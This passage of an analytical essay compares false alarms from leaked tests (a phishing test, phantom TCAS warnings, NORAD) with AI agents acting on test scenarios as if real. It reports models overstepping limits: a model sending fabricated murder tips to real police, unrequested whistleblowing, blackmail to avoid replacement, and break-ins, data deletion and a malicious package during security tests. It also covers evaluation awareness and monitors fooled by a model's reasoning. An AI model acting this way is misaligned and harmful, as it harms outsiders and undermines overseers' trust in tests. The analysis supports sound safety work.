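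Every technical sign of phishing was genuine. The page was reportedly an exact copy of the VoteBuilder login, sat on a remote server, and was built to collect passwords. A less convincing page would not have tested the staff. It differed from an attack only in what its builders meant to do with the passwords, which no examination of the page could reveal.

A second detector would not have helped either. In November 1979, satellites contradicted NORAD's display because there were no missiles to detect, but this page was real, so another security company would have agreed with Lookout. The party wrongly concluded that an enemy had built the page, but removing it was the right response until someone came forward.

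### Collision warnings with no aircraft near

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground controllers, in case pilots and controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), it transmits radio queries at 1030 MHz and listens for replies at 1090 MHz. The replies come from other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that report altitude. TCAS uses the time a reply takes to arrive to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and a special antenna to estimate its direction.

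Repeated queries show how fast the distance is shrinking. An aircraft two kilometres away and closing at 80 metres a second is 25 seconds from a collision. TCAS issues a "traffic advisory", which only alerts the crew, when a collision could happen in 20 to 48 seconds (Wise, 2025, *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*). At 15 to 35 seconds, it can issue a "resolution advisory", which tells the pilots what to do.

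*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how TCAS chooses the instruction by first projecting what would happen after a standard climb and after a standard descent. Once it has chosen a direction, it projects the result of each available instruction in that direction and looks for enough vertical separation. These calculations depend on the replies being real, and TCAS cannot authenticate them.

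Over three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, eight airliners approaching Reagan National Airport received automated warnings to descend, and three crews abandoned their landings. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from recordings of pilots and controllers and from data the aircraft broadcast. The pilots saw no other aircraft despite good visibility, and none appeared on the controllers' radar. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

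In *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, Hoag and Sirigu analysed the warnings for Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite. The area normally had fewer than three such warnings a month. The phantom aircraft always appeared at 2,300 feet, whatever the altitude of the approaching airliner. This ruled out a known fault in which TCAS mistakes its own aircraft for another, because the phantom's altitude would then have changed with the airliner's. A single crew could not have noticed the pattern without comparing several flights.

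### Who caused the warnings?

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Ted Cruz, the commerce committee's chair, blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for "improperly testing counter-drone technology". He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned both agencies against it. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025).

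The Secret Service told the magazine FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the capital region that day (*Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, 2025). A Navy official told Wise, "We weren't involved."

In April, a letter from Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described an FAA briefing to congressional staff. The FAA had analysed radio signals and traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. It had approved the system for a specific frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice. According to the letter, there were ten resolution advisories in the first week of March. This is compatible with eight aircraft on 1 March, since Wise reports more warnings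 five days later.

Wise's government source said the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory, the vice president's official residence. This could reconcile the statements if the Navy was involved only through its connection with the site and the Secret Service did not count its work there as "drone system testing". But the source did not know what the equipment was, and the two representatives were still asking whether the Secret Service had been running a test or responding to a suspected drone. It is therefore reasonable to call the episode a test, but this has not been proven.

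Longo and colleagues later used the aircraft's own data to locate the probable source. Assuming a fixed transmitter on the ground, they put its most likely position about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory. They considered the signals consistent with someone deliberately inserting a false aircraft, but did not say who was responsible. They noted that a hostile state could place a transmitter there to throw suspicion on the US government. That is possible, but the FAA found the Secret Service system by a separate method and said there were "no further issues" once it had corrected the source.

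It is less clear what the equipment was doing. Cruz described interference from a shared radio band, but accidental noise would not easily explain an aircraft that stayed at one altitude for three hours. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system might create phantom traffic to keep aircraft away from a protected area. Ryan Gerdes, a security researcher at Virginia Tech, had already told Wise that drones don't usually carry TCAS, so phantom traffic would do little to stop them.

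### Two days or half a minute

After the phishing page came down, the DNC could investigate without putting anyone at further risk. The false alarm took up some of the FBI's time, caused the party some embarrassment, and spoiled Michigan's test, which could show little about the staff's behaviour once the page was gone. Taking another day to find the organisers would have done hardly any more harm.

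Pilots have no such freedom and must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller tells them otherwise. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Crews would lose much of that protection if they stopped to check each warning.

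Obeying a false warning can also be dangerous. The crews near Washington were descending towards a runway, some at only about 1,200 feet, when TCAS warned them of an aircraft that did not exist. Longo and colleagues cite past cases in which abrupt responses to TCAS warnings injured passengers and crew.

Repeated false warnings could also make pilots slower to respond to real ones. Longo told Wise that one crew in March had ignored its advisory. Later that month, a Delta crew near the same airport received a real advisory about Air Force jets. They followed it, then asked the controller, "Was there an actual aircraft about 500 feet below us?" The question may have had nothing to do with the earlier false warnings, but if the crew had asked it before following the advisory, they would have used up the time they needed to avoid a collision.

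### Advance notice

A telephone call after the alarm would have been enough for the phishing test, but notice about a collision warning is useful only if it comes before the equipment is switched on. Even advance notice does not fully solve the problem, because pilots still cannot tell whether a particular advisory is false. Treating every advisory as false would risk missing a real event, and controllers cannot cancel an advisory.

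The main benefit of notice is that the FAA can object to the test, move it to a time without traffic, or have the equipment switched off at the first false warning. NORAD gave 72 hours' notice of its March 1980 test, which let everyone concerned recognise an error at once. In 2025 the FAA spent days looking for the source of the false warnings, according to Shepardson's *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (2026). Longo and colleagues calculated that data from the first two affected aircraft, available within 40 minutes, would have narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres.

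The Secret Service was already required to notify the FAA, so a missing rule does not explain what happened. Coordination failed again in Texas in February 2026. The FAA briefly closed the airspace over El Paso because of a military counter-drone laser, saying that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment. A Pentagon nominee replied that the agencies had coordinated for 14 months and that the law did not require FAA approval. Two weeks later a military counter-drone system apparently shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth (2026) requesting an investigation. The military seems to have mistaken another agency's ordinary flight for a threat.

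Later measures have made the duties more specific. DroneXL (2026) describes a federal rule that requires agencies such as sheriff's offices to notify air traffic control within five minutes of activating counter-drone equipment. Uncoordinated use can bring a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. Five minutes would be a great improvement on three hours of unexplained warnings, but notice given after activation could still be too late for the first crew. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment* reports that five federal departments agreed in November 2026 on a shared process for testing and deploying these systems, with FAA reviews of the risk to aircraft. The FAA had reviewed the Secret Service's system too, so the new process will also need to ensure that operators stay within the approved limits.

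### Tests that nobody announces

Security teams have a good reason to resist advance notice. Staff who expect a fake login page check web addresses more carefully than usual, so an announced test measures them at their best. The same applies to the people who handle alerts. Michigan's unannounced test happened to show that an outside company could detect a copy of the VoteBuilder page, reach the right people and get it removed within hours. An announced test would have been much weaker evidence of that.

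This argument justifies hiding a test only from the people being tested. Michigan wanted to test campaign staff, so it could have told the DNC's security chief without affecting the result. The argument hardly applies to counter-drone equipment. Its operators need to know whether the equipment works, and they learn nothing useful by surprising airline pilots. They may want to hide its capabilities from an enemy, but a confidential notice to the FAA would keep them secret.

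The usual compromise is to tell only a few people. These people, often called trusted agents or a control team, know when the test will run, which addresses or equipment it will use and how to reach the testers. They let the response develop so that the organisation can judge it, but stop it before it reaches the police or disrupts an essential service. They need the authority to do this, and at least one of them has to be available throughout the test.

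People in the Michigan party knew about the test, but Lookout had no reason to telephone them. According to Gizmodo, the organisers had not foreseen that an outsider might find the page and report it to the DNC. They could not have briefed every company that searches the web for phishing sites, just as someone evaluating an AI agent cannot brief the owner of every real website it might reach. But they could have briefed the three organisations that Lookout contacted, since anyone who found the page would probably have contacted the same ones.

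Someone at the DNC who knew about the test would still have had to compare Lookout's report with the details of the test, because a real attacker could have put up a similar page that week. Someone who knew only that a phishing test was running might have dismissed the attacker's page. With the exact web address and server, the DNC could have identified Michigan's page in minutes and continued to treat any other copy as an attack.

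## AI agents that act on test scenarios as if they were real

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, filling in web forms or sending email, without a person approving each one. An agent that can read a company's files and contact the police is in effect a warning system, because it can detect a problem, interpret it and raise an alarm. Developers test agents by giving them invented tasks and evidence. If an agent can reach the real internet during a test, its actions can affect people who don't know about the test.

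### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Anthropic was running an automated test whose task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages described the murder and had a tip form, which the model filled in.

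The model made up the tip. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Anthropic's report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The model could reach the police site because the test ran on the live web. Anthropic relied on written instructions to keep the test harmless. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it did not rule out submitting forms. A false witness statement arguably counts as destructive, but Anthropic left that judgement to the model it was testing.

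*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, classes the tip as a case in which a model submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic did not describe it as a model mistaking a test for reality. Other cases in the report include running commands on an outside server through a software flaw and reaching data that was available only for a fee. Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

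Persistence explains the tip less well than the other cases, because the model had no restriction to get around. The model may instead have been right that it was in a test but wrong to treat a real police form as part of it. It had to produce an example of a task, and an invented witness would have been harmless on a practice page.

For the police, the tip was unlabeled test input in a live system. A filter marked it as spam, and the website never forwarded it to investigators. This was lucky, because a spam filter detects junk messages and cannot check whether a witness exists. A more detailed tip might have reached a detective.

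The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Much of the delay probably came from detection. In *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Sizov (2026) reports that Anthropic found the new cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July.

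The size of the records partly explains why such a review takes months. In a September assessment of more serious incidents, Anthropic described searching about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A few polite sentences in a tip form also look much less suspicious than a break-in. Still, the police had reason to complain, because Anthropic had let a model submit forms to strangers without anyone checking them at the time. Hawaii's emergency agency was slow to correct its false missile alert but knew within minutes that it was false, while the people running the Philadelphia test apparently did not know there was anything to correct.

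### Fabricated evidence of wrongdoing

Haiku had not discovered any evidence about the murder. Other experiments give a model evidence of a crime to see whether it will report the crime without being asked.

The best-known example is in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4, the safety document Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. Testers set the model up as an assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company and gave it an email tool, documents about a plan to falsify clinical trial data, and instructions to act boldly in service of its values. The model tried to email the evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration, although nobody had asked it to contact anyone. In similar tests, it locked users out of computer systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

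Anthropic wrote that the model would "frequently" do this when the wrongdoing was egregious, the model had access to a command line, and its instructions encouraged initiative. Earlier Claude models had done the same, but less readily.

No regulator received a false report because the company, the documents and the email system were all simulated. If the model had had a working email account, the same response to the same documents would have sent a false alarm to a real regulator. The model could have reasoned soundly and still raised that alarm, much as NORAD's computers in November 1979 correctly processed test data showing an attack.

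Later experiments examined what makes a model report. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published in 2025, Agrawal and colleagues staged a range of misconduct and recorded whether agents told outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families, and the researchers also found that the set-up changed it:

| Change to the test | Effect on reporting |
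|---|---|
| Instructions that nudge the agent to act morally | Substantially higher |
| A more complex assigned task | Lower |
| More tools and a detailed workflow to follow | Lower |

None of these changes makes the company any more or less guilty. An operator who adds a sentence about integrity to an agent's instructions may therefore unknowingly lower its threshold for raising an alarm. It is also hard to quote a single reporting rate for any model, since the rate would depend on the instructions and tools in the test.

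Models have also tried to report harmless conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in invented situations. In some of them, the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Models still sometimes tried to report it, which would have been a false alarm even if every document had been genuine. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the models were responding more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any actual harm.

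Anthropic warned in the system card that such reports could misfire if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions that invite bold action. In January 2026, it published a constitution setting out how Claude should behave, in which it told Claude to treat unauthorised reporting to outsiders as essentially ruled out for now. Anthropic accepted that such reporting could be justified in principle once other options had run out. But it thought that Claude's judgement was not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society had no established way of handling reports from an AI.

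The constitution also explains why an agent is in a worse position than a human employee with the same suspicion. The agent often doesn't know the wider context and may be unable to verify a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies of the model may be running, so the same error of judgement can recur in many places. This is a common-mode failure, so asking a second copy for its opinion would offer little protection.

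The argument for letting agents contact outsiders is that some of the evidence they find will be real. An agent that never does so will leave fraud by its own user unreported to anyone outside. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by letting the model raise concerns with the people it works for and refuse to continue. That is enough if someone honest in the organisation has the authority to act. It does little if the management is responsible, but if the scenario is fabricated, it keeps the false alarm inside the organisation running the test.

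In a commentary published after the system card appeared, the technology publisher O'Reilly argued that this kind of reporting seemed confined to research and had not occurred in ordinary use. The Philadelphia tip does not contradict this, because Haiku was not acting on any suspicion, but it shows that a model can send an invented report to a real police force during a routine test.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

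Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model with good evaluation awareness might avoid reporting a fictional company to a real regulator. But it might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so the test results would mislead its developers about its usual behaviour.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. They scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

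The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. At those scores, the model would rank about 17 in every 100 such pairs wrongly, and the human judges about 8. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may score higher.

An AUC does not measure how often a model would act wrongly, because that also depends on how sure the model has to be before it treats a situation as a test. Setting that threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed events.

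Besides asking a model for its opinion, which shows only what it reports, researchers can examine its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The probe also correctly classified existing safety tests, which suggests that those tests looked artificial to the model. The paper cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the precise purpose of a test from its transcript.

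*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extended the method to six models. In every one, a probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC above 0.7 at the layer, or stage of processing, where it worked best. This is well above chance but leaves many errors, and it isn't directly comparable with Needham's scores because the prompts and methods differed. A successful probe shows only that the model contains information that distinguishes the prompts. That information may not affect the model's behavior, and it may reflect differences in style or format between the two sets of prompts.

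Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it thought it was being tested when Anthropic put it through three families of extreme scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku describes the tests, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the tests when it did not mention them. It decided not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

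This model later sent the false tip in Philadelphia. Haiku was in a test, but recognising that would not have prevented the tip. It also needed to recognise that the form led to real police officers. An evaluation-awareness score does not measure this, because it treats each situation as either a test or real.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which its output described the scenario as real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which its output described the scenario as a test. The runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the difference does not prove that the model's assessment of the scenario caused its behaviour. However, the difference is large enough that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence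 of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

The opposite error is treating a real situation as a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found a fourth incident in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

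The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. All the prompts told the model that it had no internet access. In effect, they put a test label on the real internet. None of them specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic described how the four models behaved:

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did |
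|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
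| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet examined in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from the first two models. It identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In July it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

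The best evidence for the change came from resampling experiments, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run, altered the evidence it saw and observed whether it acted differently. Clearer evidence that the environment was not a simulation made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

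The results for the other models were more mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the resampled runs.

These differences affect the remedy. If a false label caused an honest mistake, a correct label should fix it. The experiments suggest this would help Opus 4.7 but would often fail with Mythos 5, which could explain away fairly strong evidence. The testers share responsibility for that, because the false statement that there was no internet access gave Mythos 5 a ready-made explanation for anything that looked real.

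In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, the incident shows that the problem was not confined to misconfigured environments.

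Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real settings.

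The blackmail study might suggest that a model is safer when it thinks it is being tested, but in the security exercises that belief could make harmful actions more likely, because the assigned task was to attack the target. An agent that monitors a company for fraud could miss real fraud if it mistook genuine records for a planted test and ignored them.

### Isolating the tests

Anthropic responded to the October findings by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests. NORAD likewise moved its software testing to a separate facility after the 1979 false alarm.

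Isolating a test environment works whether or not the model thinks the scenario is real. Without an outside connection, Haiku could not have reached the police and Mythos 5 could not have published its package. Anthropic believes none of the four security incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

However, those environments were already supposed to be isolated, and the prompts described them that way. Testers therefore have to check the connection directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the model starts. When two organisations are involved, it also has to be clear who is responsible. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual security safeguards.

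A second safeguard monitors the model during the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

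This classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the test was expected to involve internet access. Preventing the tip would have required limiting what the model could send, for example by blocking all form submissions or having a person approve each one. Approval would be slow in a test that covers thousands of random pages. Blocking submissions would be faster and would still let the model fill in the form, so the testers could see what it was about to send.

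Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they check. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents, those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on its incorrect conclusion that the environment was simulated. The live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. A record of actual network connections would have been a better check on the model's account because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

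Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Developers cannot copy the whole open web, and saved pages may behave differently from live ones or look artificial to the model. This is a serious problem for tests of web searching and form filling. It is a much smaller problem for the whistleblowing experiments, where researchers can give the agent an email tool that reports success but stores the message instead of sending it. They can then see whom the agent tried to contact, and regulators don't receive reports about fictional companies.

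## Why a system cannot reliably recognise a realistic test

Anthropic's models often misjudged whether their surroundings were real. A better model might make this mistake less often, just as better software might have recognised that the attack shown on NORAD's display in November 1979 was simulated. But if a test produces exactly the data that a real event would produce, even a better system cannot distinguish the two using those data alone.

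### The argument

Let *x* stand for everything that reaches the system, such as a set of radar tracks, a seismogram or the text of a message. Suppose that *x* has two possible explanations: a real event, or a test that has leaked into the live system. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the odds of a real event against a test:

odds after seeing *x* = odds before seeing *x* × (probability of *x* in a real event ÷ probability of *x* in a test)

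The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If *x* is ten times as likely in a real event as in a test, the odds of a real event rise tenfold. If *x* is equally likely in both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

More computation does not help a system tell tests from real events, because its output depends only on *x* and perhaps on random numbers unrelated to the event. If each possible *x* is as common in tests as in real events, then so is each possible output. This is true for a simple threshold, a neural network and an experienced officer who sees only the screen.

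A live radar echo and a recording of it can consist of the same digits. They differ in where they came from and how they reached the system, but the input *x* does not contain that information.

The system can still be right more than half the time. If leaked tests are 100 times as common as real events, a program that labels every input a test will be right 99 per cent of the time, but it will miss every real event. Labelling more inputs as real would catch some of these events, but it would also accept the same share of the tests.

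Few tests match real events exactly, and the limit on detection loosens gradually as the match gets worse. Statisticians measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sources produce the same data equally often and 1 when they never produce the same data. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for detecting AI-written essays, states that a detector's hit rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance between tests and real events is 0.1, a filter that catches 95 per cent of leaked tests must also reject at least 85 per cent of real events.

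More data can help a system recognise a test if the test data differ at all from real data. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the related problem of detecting tampering in an AI system from its outputs alone. Enough independent samples will reveal tampering that shifts the outputs even slightly, but if the outputs do not shift, no number of samples will reveal it, however capable the examiner. A separate record of which components are installed shows whether the system was tampered with, without any need for outputs.

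A warning system has little opportunity to collect samples. It may have one alarm to judge and a few minutes to do so. The alarm may contain thousands of readings, but they all come from the same event or the same test script, so they don't provide thousands of independent chances to spot a fake.

### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that leaked tests put a mass missile attack on the display 100 times as often as real attacks do. The odds that a displayed attack is real are then 1 to 100.

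The officers then check an independent sensor. It detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

| Second sensor | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a real attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, reports nothing | 0.05 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.05 | 1 to 1,980 | 0.05% |
| Independent, reports an attack | 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| Shares the test feed, reports an attack | 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

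If an independent sensor reports nothing, a real attack becomes about 20 times less likely than before. If it confirms the warning, a real attack becomes far more likely, but the odds are still only about even because leaked tests were so much more common to begin with. If another independent sensor of the same quality also reported an attack, the odds would rise to about 90 to 1. This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, which requires checking rocket heat against radar echoes.

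The last row shows a common-mode failure. The second display repeats the first, so it would report an attack whether the data came from a real event or a test, and its agreement adds no evidence.

Even an occasional link between the sensors makes a confirmation much weaker evidence of an attack. If one leaked test in ten also reaches the second sensor's display, that sensor reports an attack in about 11 per cent of leaks instead of 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a confirmation then drops from 95 to about 9, and the probability of a real attack after a confirmation drops from 49 to 8 per cent.

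A hidden link between two sensors weakens silence as evidence much less than it weakens agreement. If the second sensor is silent, the odds of a real attack are still only about 1 to 1,780, because a real attack would rarely leave it silent. The officers in November 1979 relied on silence from the satellites and radars. A hidden link would be much more likely to mislead an officer who took agreement between two sensors as proof of an attack.

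The starting odds matter just as much. In a severe crisis, an attack might seem as likely as a leaked test. If the same sensor stayed silent, the odds of a real attack would be about 1 to 20, a 5 per cent chance that few commanders would find reassuring, even though the equipment had performed as before.

### Why backups, checksums and confidence scores do not help

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts. The list of NORAD's planned improvements in Hart and Goldwater includes software that would switch from the primary warning computer to a secondary one if the first failed, providing "100 percent backup" of missile-warning processing. This protects against a broken computer, but if a simulated attack enters both computers, the backup will display it too.

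Having three computers vote on the answer does not protect a system against false input. If each computer goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, two or more will go wrong together only about three times in a million, so a majority vote is very reliable against such faults. But when all three receive the same false input, they can work perfectly and still agree on the wrong conclusion every time.

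Checksums, which NORAD added in 1980 to catch altered digits, have the same limit, because a test message that arrives undamaged passes the check.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. The missile warning system described in the instruction sends sensor messages over both a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. When the fast copy arrives, the receiving computer discards the slow one. Using two paths makes delivery more likely, but the second copy contains no new evidence, and the computer does not count it as a second report.

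According to Hayes, the system that warns regional commanders of missiles is separate from the one that warns the president, but the two share satellites and ground stations. A fault in a shared component could therefore affect both, which people comparing displays can easily overlook. If the two systems agreed, officers would need to know which parts they share before treating the agreement as confirmation.

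The instruction's best rating for regional coverage also requires two infrared satellites to view an area from different angles, which helps locate and identify a missile. But both satellites detect heat, so a radar is a better check on whether a heat source is a missile. Even a radar helps against leaked test data only if its readings bypass the point where the test data entered.

According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". It also repeatedly requires "unambiguous" warning, which Hayes considers unrealistic because real information is usually degraded. Clear data is also a poor sign that an attack is real, because a scripted attack can be less ambiguous than a real one.

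A machine-learned detector's confidence score also depends on the input, so it may not be lower for a realistic test. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved that such scores cannot detect a change better than chance if only the correct answers have changed and the inputs have the same distribution as before. The paper is mainly about models that rank shares, but it includes an experiment with 10,000 small images.

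When the images were corrupted, the model's pooled uncertainty detected the change with an AUC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUC was exactly 0.500, which is no better than chance. A realistic test resembles the second case because the data look the same as in a real attack, but the correct response is different.

A system can also measure confidence by changing the input slightly and checking whether the answer changes. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for detecting satellite manoeuvres that reruns each detection with about 30 small changes that imitate measurement errors. An alert that disappears after a tiny change was probably caused by noise. But the system should still detect a large, clear manoeuvre from a test script in every rerun, because each rerun starts from the same false data.

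### How realistic are actual tests?

The argument applies only to the extent that a test resembles a real event, and many tests do not. The erratic missile counts of June 1980, for example, put the likelihood ratio far below 1 even before anyone checked the sensors.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 had a similar weakness. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the content of the warning because the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, which affected how often it was likely to be wrong.

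Sunlight caused the alarm that Petrov doubted, so nobody had designed it to be convincing. His first objection was that it showed too few missiles, but someone writing a test of a mass attack would include far more, as NORAD's scenario did in 1979. His second objection, that the system was unproven, would still apply to a new system but would weaken as the system built up a good record.

AI models can recognise many of their own tests for the same reason that officers rejected the June data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model to classify records of its work as tests or ordinary use. The model correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of conventional tests. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

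The model also classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests. Many of these seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Mislabelling a homework question is harmless in a research tool, but a warning system that ignored everything resembling a test would miss real events through the same error.

The researchers then tried to make the tests more realistic. They took real conversations, kept everything up to a user's latest message, and had the model write a new reply. The share of these conversations classified as tests fell to no more than 2.6 times the share for real traffic.

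Simulating an agent's work was harder, because an agent runs commands and reads files whose contents change. Williams and colleagues used a second model to invent the results of those commands. They showed a third model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four more resources:

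- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code from the time of that session
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

The error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment shows how quickly a judge can lose the ability to spot tests once developers remove the flaws that gave them away. A more capable judge might still find a difference, so the result does not prove the simulations were perfect.

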